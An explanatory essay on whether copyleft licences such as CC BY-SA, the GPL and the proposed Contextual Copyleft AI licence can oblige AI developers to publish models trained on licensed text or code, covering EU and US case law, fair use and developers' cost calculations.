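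If the model instead reproduces a distinctive paragraph of the article, a user who publishes that paragraph generally needs permission, which the licence gives on ShareAlike terms. Not knowing where the paragraph came from is no defence. Szkalej and Senftleben think the company might also be responsible. They compare it to the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay and to a seller of media players with links to pirated films already installed, both of which the EU court held liable for giving the public access to other people's works. But this liability would cover only the copied paragraph and would not require the company to open the model.

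### Why an opt-out is not enough

Article 4 allows copyright owners to opt out of text and data mining by expressly reserving the use of their works. A commercial developer then needs their permission. Universities and other research organisations do not, because Article 3 gives them a separate exception for scientific research, which copyright owners cannot opt out of.

The form of an opt-out is disputed. The directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example for online works. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, courts in Hamburg and Amsterdam have differed over whether a declaration written for people is enough or software must be able to act on it. Wikipedia faces a further difficulty because its editors keep the copyright in what they write, so a long article can have hundreds of owners.

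The larger problem is the licence that those owners have already granted. If they wrote an opt-out into CC BY-SA, a developer could reply that the licence, including the opt-out, does not apply where an exception does. Creative Commons has therefore said that any opt-out must be separate from the licence, but Szkalej and Senftleben doubt that a separate one would be easy to enforce.

Even if an opt-out is valid, the developer still has permission under CC BY-SA. The licence lets anyone copy the article for any purpose, so a developer could copy it for training and owe nothing until it shared the article or an adaptation. A technical barrier might not help either, because under the licence the owners give up the right to stop people bypassing access controls to do what it permits.

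The clause on exceptions also weakens the Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. If the mining exception applies, a commercial AI developer doesn't need the licence and can ignore the restriction, even if a photographer chose that licence to keep such developers away. Some lawyers think a ban on commercial use could itself count as an opt-out. Szkalej and Senftleben are hesitant, because the licence plainly gives exceptions priority.

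### Two options for the commons

Szkalej and Senftleben see two ways forward for the Creative Commons community. The first is to accept that copyright exceptions take priority over the licence. Developers could then train freely on Wikipedia. ShareAlike would still cover translations and other traditional adaptations, but it would hardly matter for AI. This would respect Creative Commons' long-standing principle that a licence should not take away freedoms the law gives to readers, researchers and parodists.

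Alternatively, the community can use the opt-out to bargain with developers. Copyright owners would reserve their work from mining and offer a new licence that permits training in return for openness. The arrangement would work as follows:

1. The developer accepts the licence before copying the articles, and agrees to put the finished model under ShareAlike terms.
2. Anyone who receives the model agrees to the same terms and promises to pass them on.
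3. A company that runs the model as a service requires its users to put the output under ShareAlike terms too, for example by refusing to answer until they agree.

These duties come from a contract, so nobody has to prove that the weights contain any of Wikipedia's text. The community could also apply them only to models, not to their output. That seems wise, since a shopkeeper who used a model to write a leaflet would otherwise have to let competitors reuse it.

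But a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a user publishes an answer that contains no protected text, a stranger who copies it is not bound, and neither is someone who obtains leaked weights. A developer who trained without accepting the licence would infringe copyright by copying the articles, but probably not by distributing the finished model. Authors would also have trouble discovering a breach unless the model reproduced something they recognised. And because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, developers could keep using existing copies of Wikipedia under the old terms.

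A new licence would also have to settle whether developers must release their models, or must use ShareAlike terms only if they choose to release them. Szkalej and Senftleben's proposal can be read either way. The choice matters a great deal for proliferation risk, because a developer whose model turned out to be good at hacking could keep it private if release were optional, but would have to publish the weights if release were mandatory. That duty would arise because the training data included encyclopaedia articles, which have little to do with how dangerous the model is. Neither version could easily include a list of forbidden uses, since ShareAlike prevents people from adding restrictions.

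Many developers would probably avoid the stricter rule by leaving Wikipedia out. Szkalej and Senftleben accept that the licensing strategy depends on how much developers want the material and whether they can find a substitute. Wikipedia has some bargaining power, but a company seems unlikely to publish a model worth billions to keep one source that it could partly replace. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence applies a similar bargain to program code.

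### From CC signals to a contract

Creative Commons has left its licences unchanged. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) explains that the licences deal only with copyright and related rights, and expressly rule out extra restrictions on uses outside those rights. People can rely on a Creative Commons licence because its terms are standard, and an AI clause could undermine that. The organisation's supporters are also divided, perhaps irreconcilably, between those who regard any attempt to control uses outside copyright as a betrayal and those who think it essential.

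The organisation's advice to authors has hardly changed either. In September 2026, Creative Commons' *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* again encouraged them to choose the most flexible licence that suits their purpose. It acknowledged that the original advice had assumed reuse by people, and that licensing cannot solve every problem AI creates. The organisation says that in many cases the conditions of its licences do not apply to training, but that in others they might.

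In June 2025 Creative Commons announced CC signals, a set of standard statements that the owner of a collection could attach to it to tell AI developers how they would like it to be used. *CC signals* (2025), a blog post from the launch, lists requests for credit, for a direct contribution such as payment, and for a contribution to the wider ecosystem. Owners could use another signal, called "open", to ask that the AI system itself be open. This was close to a reciprocal openness obligation, but it was only a request, and Creative Commons was relying on developers to honour it because of shared norms.

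Supporters told Creative Commons that requests without enforcement would not change the balance of power, and by April 2026 the organisation agreed. In May, its *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) announced that credit should be required and that Creative Commons would develop legally enforceable terms for access to large collections. Uses in the public interest would be exempt.

The result is a standard contract for institutions that offer bulk access to their collections, such as through dataset downloads or a connection for automated requests. Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, joined a meeting in Chicago on 2 and 3 November 2026 to refine the contract. Creative Commons plans to release a version for public testing in early 2027, so as of December 2026 the contract does not yet bind anyone.

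Because the contract doesn't depend on copyright, an institution could use it even for public-domain works. A commercial developer that signed it would have to keep its promises even where the mining exception would otherwise let it copy for free. But a developer that collected the same material from public web pages would not have signed the contract. An institution's bargaining power therefore comes from offering something better than crawling, such as complete, well-organised data and a reliable connection.

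Creative Commons has so far emphasised credit, transparency and the upkeep of collections, rather than the release of model weights. Automated access by AI developers puts a heavy load on the institutions' computer systems. A contract could require developers to help pay for this without requiring them to publish a dangerous model.

### The case against a stricter licence

A stricter licence could harm the commons more than it harms AI developers. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for Creative Commons, Hollich (2026) warns that restrictive licences can make a work less usable for people while doing little to prevent AI use. For example, some academic publishers now recommend a licence that forbids commercial use and adaptations. A teacher who wants to translate an article for a class has to respect that licence, but a company that trains under the mining exception does not.

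Technical barriers have similar side effects. Creative Commons reports that news sites' efforts to block bots also hinder archives, and that charges for automated access to the social network X have shut out researchers. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, fears that people will feel forced to choose between a free-for-all and closing off access altogether.

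Another objection is that licences with different conditions may be incompatible in one dataset. A ShareAlike licence that covered training would require the model to be free for everyone to reuse. An article in Bot Populi describes the Nwulite Obodo licence for African language datasets, which is permissive for users in developing countries but can require those in richer countries to pay royalties, share infrastructure or give something else back. If both licences extended to trained models, a developer could not combine Wikipedia with such a dataset without breaching one of them, because it would have to let European companies use the model freely while also requiring something in return. Small languages would suffer most, since their developers have few other sources to use.

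Careful drafting could reduce this problem, since a licence can name others as compatible, as CC BY-SA already does. But the Nwulite Obodo licence exists because its creators did not want rich companies to have their data on the same terms as everyone else, so a compatibility clause could defeat its purpose.

Compliance would also be harder for a university group than for a large company. The company can hire lawyers, keep records of every source and buy replacements for any text whose conditions it dislikes. The university group may depend on Wikipedia because it is free and covers so many languages. It would have to trace every ShareAlike passage in datasets that other people compiled, and its open records would make its mistakes easier to find than those of a company that kept its training data secret.

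Supporters can answer that ShareAlike is a small burden on developers who already publish their work, but it would still restrict some of them. The Swiss developers of Apertus chose a permissive licence, and a ShareAlike condition on Wikipedia's text would require them to give up that licence for future versions. Some supporters would welcome the change because it would stop companies from releasing closed versions of work that volunteers and taxpayers had made open. But the condition would restrict Apertus well before it opened any model whose developer could train without Wikipedia.

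## GitHub Copilot and whether model weights inherit code licences

Program code looks like a better basis for a duty to open models than encyclopaedia text, because the GPL includes a duty to supply source code and programmers have enforced it for decades. But the best-known lawsuit over an AI coding assistant, *Doe v. GitHub*, has mostly been about missing credits and has not settled whether a model inherits the licence of the code it learned from.

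### The programmers' lawsuit

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source code. It worked with OpenAI to develop Copilot, a paid assistant that suggests code to programmers. In November 2022 several anonymous programmers sued all three companies on behalf of everyone in their position. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), the appeal court's opinion, summarises their complaint that the companies trained Copilot on billions of lines of public code and that it sometimes reproduced the programmers' own work "essentially verbatim".

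The programmers had published their code under various licences. Doe 1, for example, used the permissive MIT licence. Such licences commonly require attribution, meaning that any copy must include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence itself. The programmers objected that Copilot left out all three.

The plaintiffs relied on section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) rather than suing for ordinary copyright infringement. An infringement claim would have invited a fair-use defence, and American authors generally have to register a work before they can bring one. Section 1202(b) forbids people to intentionally remove or alter "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms. Each violation carries damages of at least $2,500. The original complaint counted three violations for each of Copilot's 1.2 million users, which would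 come to $9 billion.

In May 2023 the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed most of the original claims, including fraud and interference with contracts, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He also found that the programmers could not yet seek money, so they added examples of Copilot reproducing code by three of them. They alleged that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modified one, according to a later order, the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc* (2024). This hurt their case, because Tigar read section 1202(b) of the DMCA as covering only identical copies. In 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claims again, this time permanently. The claims for breach of contract survived, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024).

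Tigar let the programmers appeal at once on the DMCA question. The publishers' association STM and the Authors Guild supported them, arguing that nothing in the statute requires an identical copy. If it did, a company could avoid liability by changing a few words of a text.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

On 16 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal. Judge Eric Miller focused on the words "remove or alter" in the law, reasoning that removing a notice means taking it off a copy of an existing work. By the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new code that never had a notice, so leaving one out does not break this law.

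*Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for the defendants, accepts that the ruling is not a blanket defence. A close resemblance between two pieces of code can still be evidence that someone removed a notice.

The programmers also argued that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data. The court declined to consider this "input" theory because the programmers had not raised it properly. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* describes the result as the dismissal of a case, but the appeal concerned only part of the case.

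| Question | Result of the appeal |
| --- | --- |
| Could the programmers bring the DMCA claim at all? | Yes, because they plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury |
| Does Copilot break section 1202(b) by omitting notices from new code? | No, on the facts alleged |
| Did the companies break it by removing notices from the training data? | Not decided, because the programmers had forfeited the argument |
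| Did the companies breach the open-source licences? | Not decided, because the contract claims were not part of the appeal |
| Was the training fair use? | Not decided |
| Do the weights contain the code, or derive from it? | Not decided |

CCIA's brief had argued that the training was fair use, but the court did not need to decide that, so CCIA's headline goes too far in crediting the court with saving AI training. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, more accurately describes the outcome as a refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also opposed the programmers' reading. Anthropic cited the ruling the next day against a DMCA claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub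 ruling supports* (2026).

Even a complete win would not have given Doe 1 a claim to Copilot's weights. The MIT licence requires a notice, so GitHub could comply by displaying the notice beside a matching suggestion or by blocking the suggestion. GitHub also has a defence that most developers lack, because its terms of service separately permit it to analyse users' code on its servers. To claim the model itself, a plaintiff would need to have released their code under a share-alike licence and would have to argue a more ambitious legal theory.

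### The theory that a model inherits the GPL

Some programmers believe that a model trained on GPL code must itself be under the GPL. For that to be true, five things have to hold:

1. The weights contain protected code from a GPL program, or are a derivative work of it.
2. The developer distributes the weights.
3. The developer needs the GPL's permission to do so, because neither fair use nor another exception applies.
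4. The licence then covers the whole model, and not just the code inside it.
5. A model has something that counts as its "source code", which the developer can supply.

Version 3 of the GPL lets anyone copy and run a program without conditions as long as they do not pass it on. A company that downloads GPL code and trains a model for its own staff therefore complies with the licence, even if a court rejects its fair-use defence.

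A derivative work must include some of the original author's protected expression. A model that has learned from a thousand programs how to sort a list has learned a method, which copyright does not protect. Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025), a Californian lawyer's guide, reports that no court has ruled that training on GPL code puts a model under the GPL. It adds that the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, have been cautious about the idea. The claim that a model is a derivative work is more plausible if the model has memorised recognisable passages.

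Copilot's subscribers receive suggestions while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the ordinary GPL's duty to share, which depends on distribution, would not arise. The Affero GPL would apply to a hosted service only if the model counted as a modified version of the Affero-licensed program. The ordinary GPL would therefore bind developers who already publish their weights but not closed services, which is roughly the opposite of what the theory's supporters want.

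Fair use would remove the need for a licence, but a court might judge training and release separately. It could find it fair to copy a program to train a model, but unfair to distribute weights that reproduce the program.

The GPL's wording most helps the theory that weights inherit code licences when the question is whether the licence covers the whole model. Version 2 says that a work containing any part of the program must carry the licence "as a whole", so one memorised device driver might be enough to bring the entire model under it. The licence exempts independent works that merely share a disk with the program, but a memorised driver is spread across the weights, not stored in a separate file.

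The same wording creates a serious problem when a model has memorised code from several projects. The Linux kernel is available only under version 2 of the GPL, and Bash, a command-line program, is under version 3. Each version would require the whole model to be licensed under that version's terms, and the two are incompatible. Under version 3, someone who cannot satisfy all their obligations at once may not distribute the work at all. A model that had also memorised newspaper articles would contain text that nobody had licensed for release. If the theory were correct, developers of large general-purpose models would probably be forbidden to distribute them rather than required to publish them.

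The GPL defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". For a model, that could mean the weights, in which case a developer who has published them has already done most of what the licence requires. If it means the training data, the developer would have to publish a lot of material that belongs to other people. Terms.Law concludes that the GPL's drafters did not have models in mind.

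It is also unsettled whether copyright protects the weights themselves. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), by the European free-software association FSFE, explains that nobody can apply licence terms, including copyleft, to something that copyright does not protect. If copyright doesn't protect weights, the kernel's authors could still control copies of their code inside a model, but it is hard to see what a licence on the rest of the weights would do.

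The GPL has a much clearer effect on output. Suppose a programmer accepts a 30-line function from a coding assistant and ships it in a closed product, and the function is a copy of GPL code. The programmer may then have to release the product's source code or replace the function, whether or not the model itself is under the GPL.

### A small model that reproduces Linux

A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum built a model to show what happens if people ignore the licences on training data. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* describes a network with 5 million weights that memorises and reproduces version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, released in 1994 under version 2 of the GPL. The contributor put the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The model complied with the draft Open Source AI Definition then under discussion, although the contributor considered it just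 a compressed copy of the kernel.

The post compares this to leaving out 5 per cent of the files in Ghostscript (a program for displaying documents), compressing the rest and releasing the result under the Apache licence. Nobody would accept that the compression had removed the original licence.

The example shows that a model can memorise a program, so that its weights contain a copy. Calling the weights "parameters" does not change what a user can get out of them. The person who trained the model also cannot cancel the kernel authors' rights by attaching an MIT licence. A fair-use defence would be weak, because the model has no evident purpose except to reproduce the code.

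The case for treating this model as GPL software is therefore quite strong. But enforcing the licence would reveal almost nothing new, because the kernel's source code has been public for more than thirty years and the contributor had already published the weights and training code.

A large model has far fewer weights for each token of its training text than the small model had. Linux 1.0 has about 176,000 lines, or 1.8 million tokens if a line is about ten tokens long, so the small model had nearly three weights for every token. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its initial training run used 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 for every weight. It could not have stored all its training text the way the small model stored Linux.

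The model could still have stored some of its training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022), which the forum post cites, tested how often models continue a passage from their training data word for word. Memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times the passage appeared in the data, and the length of the prompt. The paper estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

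The contributor later tried GPT-4o, at the time one of OpenAI's main models, on a file from a recent version of the kernel. The kernel is unusually easy for a model to memorise because thousands of copies are online. A model that can recite part of it may be unable to recite a small project that few people have copied. Each programmer who wants to rely on memorisation would have to show that a particular model reproduces their own code, as the plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* discovered.

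### Munich and London on whether weights contain copies

European courts have considered whether a model that has memorised songs or photographs contains copies of them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the words existed only as probabilities spread across the weights. It also held that the EU's text and data mining exception did not apply, because the exception permits copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of works in a model.

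The 2025 ruling was a first-instance decision open to appeal, but the same court took a similar view in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, explains that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. These formats discard some detail to save space, but an MP3 file still contains the song. The court found infringement in the training, the model, the service and the output. It also found that Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

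The High Court in London reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that these weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty challenged the ruling in the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the appeal will leave some issues open.

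The Freelance says that the Suno judgment directly contradicts the London one. The judges did describe models differently, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA could show the court lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. Getty's case about the weights depended on a legal argument that a model could be an infringing copy because of how the developer had made it, even if it contained no photographs, so Getty did not need to show that Stable Diffusion had memorised particular ones.

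A programmer with evidence like GEMA's would probably have a strong case in Munich. If a model reproduced a long GPL function on request, a court there could find that the weights contain a copy of the function and that the developer needs permission to distribute it. This would establish only the first part of the inheritance theory. The Munich rulings would be of little help to a programmer who could show only that their code was in the training data. That programmer would need a court to accept Getty's argument.

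### Fair use in the United States

American courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Judge Alsup's 2025 ruling for Anthropic on training relied heavily on the first factor, because he thought a model that writes new text serves a very different purpose from the books it learned from.

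Two days later another Californian judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that Meta's training on books by thirteen authors was also fair use, but his reasons were less encouraging for AI developers. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, and Meta won largely because the authors had produced too little evidence of this. In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

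The first American appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, trained a search tool for lawyers on material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross had infringed it.

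It is unclear how far this ruling extends. Ross's tool helped lawyers find existing judgments and did not write anything. Ross also competed directly with Westlaw, which makes its position unusually weak. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expected the ruling's reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

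Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. This rule matters for software because a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, can be written in only a few sensible ways, so its author may have nothing to enforce. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code when it copied them for the Android phone system, partly because those lines were closely tied to how programmers call standard functions.

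Market harm is also harder to prove for GPL code than for Westlaw's headnotes, because the code's authors let everyone use it for free. But a company that offers its program under the GPL and sells a separate licence to customers who want to keep their changes private might lose sales if an AI system wrote a close substitute. A volunteer who mainly wants improvements to stay free suffers a harm that courts find difficult to price. The existing rulings therefore give little reason to expect the same answer for every GPL project, and they do not show that training on GPL code is always fair use.

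### What a successful programmer could get

Suppose a developer publishes a coding model under a closed licence, and a programmer proves that the weights contain a GPL device driver she wrote and that fair use does not apply. It may seem natural for the court to order the developer to put the model under the GPL.

But breaking the GPL's conditions is copyright infringement, for which the usual remedies are damages and an order to stop. The developer could make future distribution lawful by publishing under the GPL. Withdrawing the model or retraining it without the driver would also end the infringement, so a court has little reason to order publication.

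The Munich rulings followed this pattern. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages to the artists, and *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (ntv, 2026) reports that Suno may no longer use certain songs. The order protects particular works but does not give GEMA or the public a right to the model.

Damages for infringing a free software licence are hard to measure because there may be no licence fee to base them on. In the United States an author can ask for a fixed sum of up to $30,000 for each work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, but usually only if they registered the work before the infringement began, and many volunteers never register anything. Damages are easier to measure for companies that also sell an alternative licence. In 2024 a Paris court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 to Entr'Ouvert,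 a small software firm, for using its GPL library in a government website without following the licence.

Enforcement has sometimes led companies to publish code. After complaints in 2003 that Linksys used GPL software in a popular home router, the company released the router's source code, and volunteers developed it into OpenWrt, an operating system for many other routers. Linksys made its money from hardware, so publishing the code cost it fairly little. A developer whose business depends on keeping a model closed would rather pay the driver's author or train a replacement.

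An author could instead argue that the GPL is a contract and ask the court for specific performance, an order to carry out a promise. The Software Freedom Conservancy took this approach in 2021, when it sued the television maker Vizio for the source code of its televisions' software. But courts usually grant specific performance only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they consider whether the order would be fair and practical. Vizio's source code was an identifiable set of files that the GPL was plainly written to cover. To extend the same order to a model, a court would have to accept all five parts of the inheritance theory and then decide whether the weights, the training data or both must be published.

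The judge could also consider the danger of releasing a model with hacking abilities, especially as the GPL forbids the developer from adding a list of prohibited uses. An injunction against distributing the driver would protect its author without giving the model to attackers.

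## The Contextual Copyleft AI licence

Courts have not decided whether a model trained on GPL code inherits the GPL, a licence whose drafters did not have models in mind. A new licence could refer to models explicitly. In *The Case for Contextual Copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2025) proposed the Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence, which would extend the duties attached to open-source code to any generative model trained on that code.

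The five authors include Luciano Floridi, who leads Yale's Digital Ethics Center. They posted a preprint in July 2025, and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published the article on 4 February 2026, according to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*.

### What a developer would have to publish

The code's author would attach the licence, since only a copyright owner can license a work. The licence would bind a company that trains a model on the code, even if the company has never dealt with the author.

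The other details are less settled. DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026) reported in June that nobody had issued a final licence text. It describes a duty to disclose "key elements" of a system, including the model's design and training data. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* likewise refers to key information about the architecture and training data. Neither report mentions the weights or training code. By contrast, the Open Source AI Definition requires the weights and code but accepts a description of the data.

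If the licence covers a model's weights, it would be both more useful and more dangerous, because programmers and attackers alike could run the model without paying to train it. Copyleft normally covers the derivative work itself, which under this proposal is the model, so a final text might well include the weights.

A final text would also have to specify when the duty begins. If it began only when a company distributed the model, as under the GPL, a closed service such as Copilot would be exempt. If it began when the company offered a hosted service, as under the Affero GPL, the licence would cover most commercial models. A duty that began with training would cover even models used only internally.

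### Legal feasibility and fair use

In the first part of their three-part evaluation, the authors consider whether current copyright law allows such a licence. Their case depends on a model counting as a derivative work of the code. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright at each stage of building and using generative AI, supports them, calling a model "most likely a derivative work". It concludes that someone who trains a model on works under a Creative Commons licence that forbids adaptations may compile them into a dataset but probably may not share the resulting model. If a court disagreed, the CCAI licence could not change the result by declaring every model a derivative work, because a copyright owner cannot use a licence to expand the rights the law grants.

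The licence also binds developers only if they need permission to train on the code. Digital Watch reports the paper's conclusion that the licence may be feasible provided that training on open-source software is not fair use. If such training is fair use, developers need no permission and can ignore the CCAI licence, just as they could ignore the GPL. Calling the model a derivative work would not change this, because fair use covers derivative works as well as exact copies.

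American courts have ruled both for and against fair use, and other countries have their own rules. Hollich lists an Indian case, *ANI Media v. OpenAI*, as treating training as fair dealing, a similar but usually narrower doctrine. The licence might therefore have no effect in India.

In the EU, the licence depends on the author opting out of the text-and-data-mining exception. It has an advantage over Wikipedia's licence because new code carries no earlier permission that AI developers could rely on instead. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is unsettled what counts as a machine-readable opt-out beyond robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid. Programmers who publish on GitHub do not control its robots.txt, so they would need courts to accept a statement in the project itself as an opt-out.

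If courts did accept it, the opt-out could apply even to training outside the EU. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and one of its recitals extends this to models trained elsewhere but sold in the EU. European open-source developers might not welcome more opt-outs. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), which studied projects including the Dutch language model GPT-NL, found that developers already struggle to comply with opt-outs because there is no standard machine-readable information about which rights have been reserved. It also found that rules on sharing data differ across the EU, which would make a duty to publish training data hard to meet.

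### Copyleft for software and for models

The second part of the evaluation compares the policy case for copyleft in ordinary software with the case in AI. Programmers have extended copyleft before, as inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* recounts. Some manufacturers built devices with free software but designed the hardware to reject modified versions, so version 3 of the GPL required them to supply the keys and instructions for installing changes. The Affero GPL likewise extended copyleft to hosted services. In both cases, companies had followed the older licence while denying users the freedom it was supposed to protect. A closed model trained on free software looks like another such case.

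*The case for contextual copyleft* (2026), the journal version, claims that the licence would give programmers more control over their code, encourage open-source AI, and reduce open-washing, the practice of marketing a system as open while keeping important parts closed. The effect on open-washing is the easiest to see, because supposedly open developers withhold training data more often than anything else. The licence would encourage open-source AI by creating a pool of code that only open developers could use, so the strength of this effect depends on how much good code is in the pool.

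The comparison with software is weaker on proportion, because a company that ships a modified GPL program has usually built on most of that program, whereas one project might make up a millionth of a model's training data. inno3 objects that the CCAI licence could reach beyond the software it covers and so conflict with the Open Source Definition. That definition, the older standard for software licences, says that a licence must not impose conditions on other independent works. If the CCAI licence didn't meet it, many projects and companies would probably refuse to use code under the licence.

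The duty could also conflict with other people's rights, as a claim under the GPL would. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) advises programmers to be wary of strong copyleft, which covers a whole derivative work, because they may need to share more than they want to or "are legally allowed to".

### Misuse and the timing of regulation

The third part weighs benefits against risks. Shanklin and colleagues concede that open-source AI is riskier than ordinary open-source software, especially because of direct misuse. They call complementary regulation "essential" and consider the licence viable only where strong rules on responsible use exist. Digital Watch cites rules against manipulative or deceptive uses of AI as an example.

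Such rules can still work after a developer has published a model. If a company uses the model to build a shopping assistant that deceives customers, a regulator can fine the company and order it to stop. But the regulator may never identify a criminal who downloads the model to find flaws in hospital software.

Regulation has to act before publication to prevent this second kind of harm. Somebody would have to test the finished model and have the power to suspend the duty to release it. The author of the code is badly placed to do this. The author of a date-formatting library, for example, may choose the licence years before a company trains a model on it, and cannot know whether that model will be good at hacking.

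A government could forbid the release of a dangerous model even if the licence required it. If the licence's duty to release began on distribution, the developer could obey both the ban and the licence by keeping the model private, but if it began with training, the developer would breach the licence as soon as the government blocked publication. A duty that began on distribution would therefore be much safer, but closed services could avoid it more easily.

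A licence that required only the architecture and the data would carry less risk. Most of the data would be code that anyone can already download, and an attacker would still have to pay for training. But it would also help ordinary programmers least, because they cannot afford to train a model either. If the licence requires weights, the regulation that the authors call complementary has to be in place before a model is released, because it cannot recall the model afterwards.

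### A code model with 200 licensed repositories

Suppose a company wants to train a coding model on 10,000 repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. Of these, 200 carry a version of the CCAI licence that requires the company to publish the model's weights. These figures are invented for illustration.

The company would earn $50 million from the model if it kept the model closed, and $20 million less if it published it, because competitors could then offer the same model. If the repositories are all equally useful and earnings fall in proportion to the number left out, training without the 200 would reduce earnings by 2 per cent, or $1 million. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since the model would learn most of the same things from the other 9,800.

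The company could instead use all the code and rely on fair use. It expects to spend $1 million on lawyers and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of losing. Losing would cost another $6 million: $5 million for damages and retraining, and the $1 million cost of doing without the code. The expected cost is $1 million plus 30 per cent of $6 million, or $2.8 million.

| Choice | What the company does | Cost |
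| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | Trains on everything and publishes the model | $20 million |
| Exclude | Trains on the other 9,800 repositories | $1 million |
| Negotiate | Buys separate permission from the owners of the 200 | Worth paying up to $1 million in total |
| Rely on fair use | Trains on everything, keeps the model closed and defends a lawsuit | $2.8 million on average |

Excluding the licensed code costs the company only what that code adds to the model, while complying puts the earnings from the whole model at risk. The low cost of exclusion also limits what the company would pay in negotiations. A budget of $1 million leaves $5,000 for each repository, including legal costs. Contributors to open-source projects often keep the copyright in their own code, so a project with thirty contributors might need thirty signatures. The company would probably negotiate only for a few valuable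 projects with a single owner.

Each additional 100 repositories under the licence would raise the cost of exclusion by $500,000. Once the licensed share passed about 7 per cent, relying on fair use would become cheaper than exclusion. Compliance would never be the cheapest choice, even if every repository carried the licence, because a company that lost in court could still withdraw the model rather than publish it. But if courts had firmly rejected fair use, compliance would become cheaper than exclusion only when more than 4,000 of the 10,000 repositories carried the licence.

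The licence would therefore need very wide adoption before it opened many models. Until then, developers would mostly leave early adopters' code out of their training data. That might suit a programmer who dislikes AI training, but one who wanted a free coding model would not get it, and the closed model would be almost as good without the code.

Real repositories are not equally useful. The 200 might include the only large, well-written programs in an uncommon programming language, which would give their authors much more bargaining power. Finding all the licensed code can also be hard, because programmers copy files between projects. Katzy and colleagues, whose work inno3 cites, examined 171 million comments at the tops of files in training datasets, where programmers often state the licence. About 16 million, or 9 per cent, declared a strong copyleft licence. A company that checked only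 the main licence of each repository could miss some of these files, and under the CCAI licence one missed file might oblige it to publish the model.

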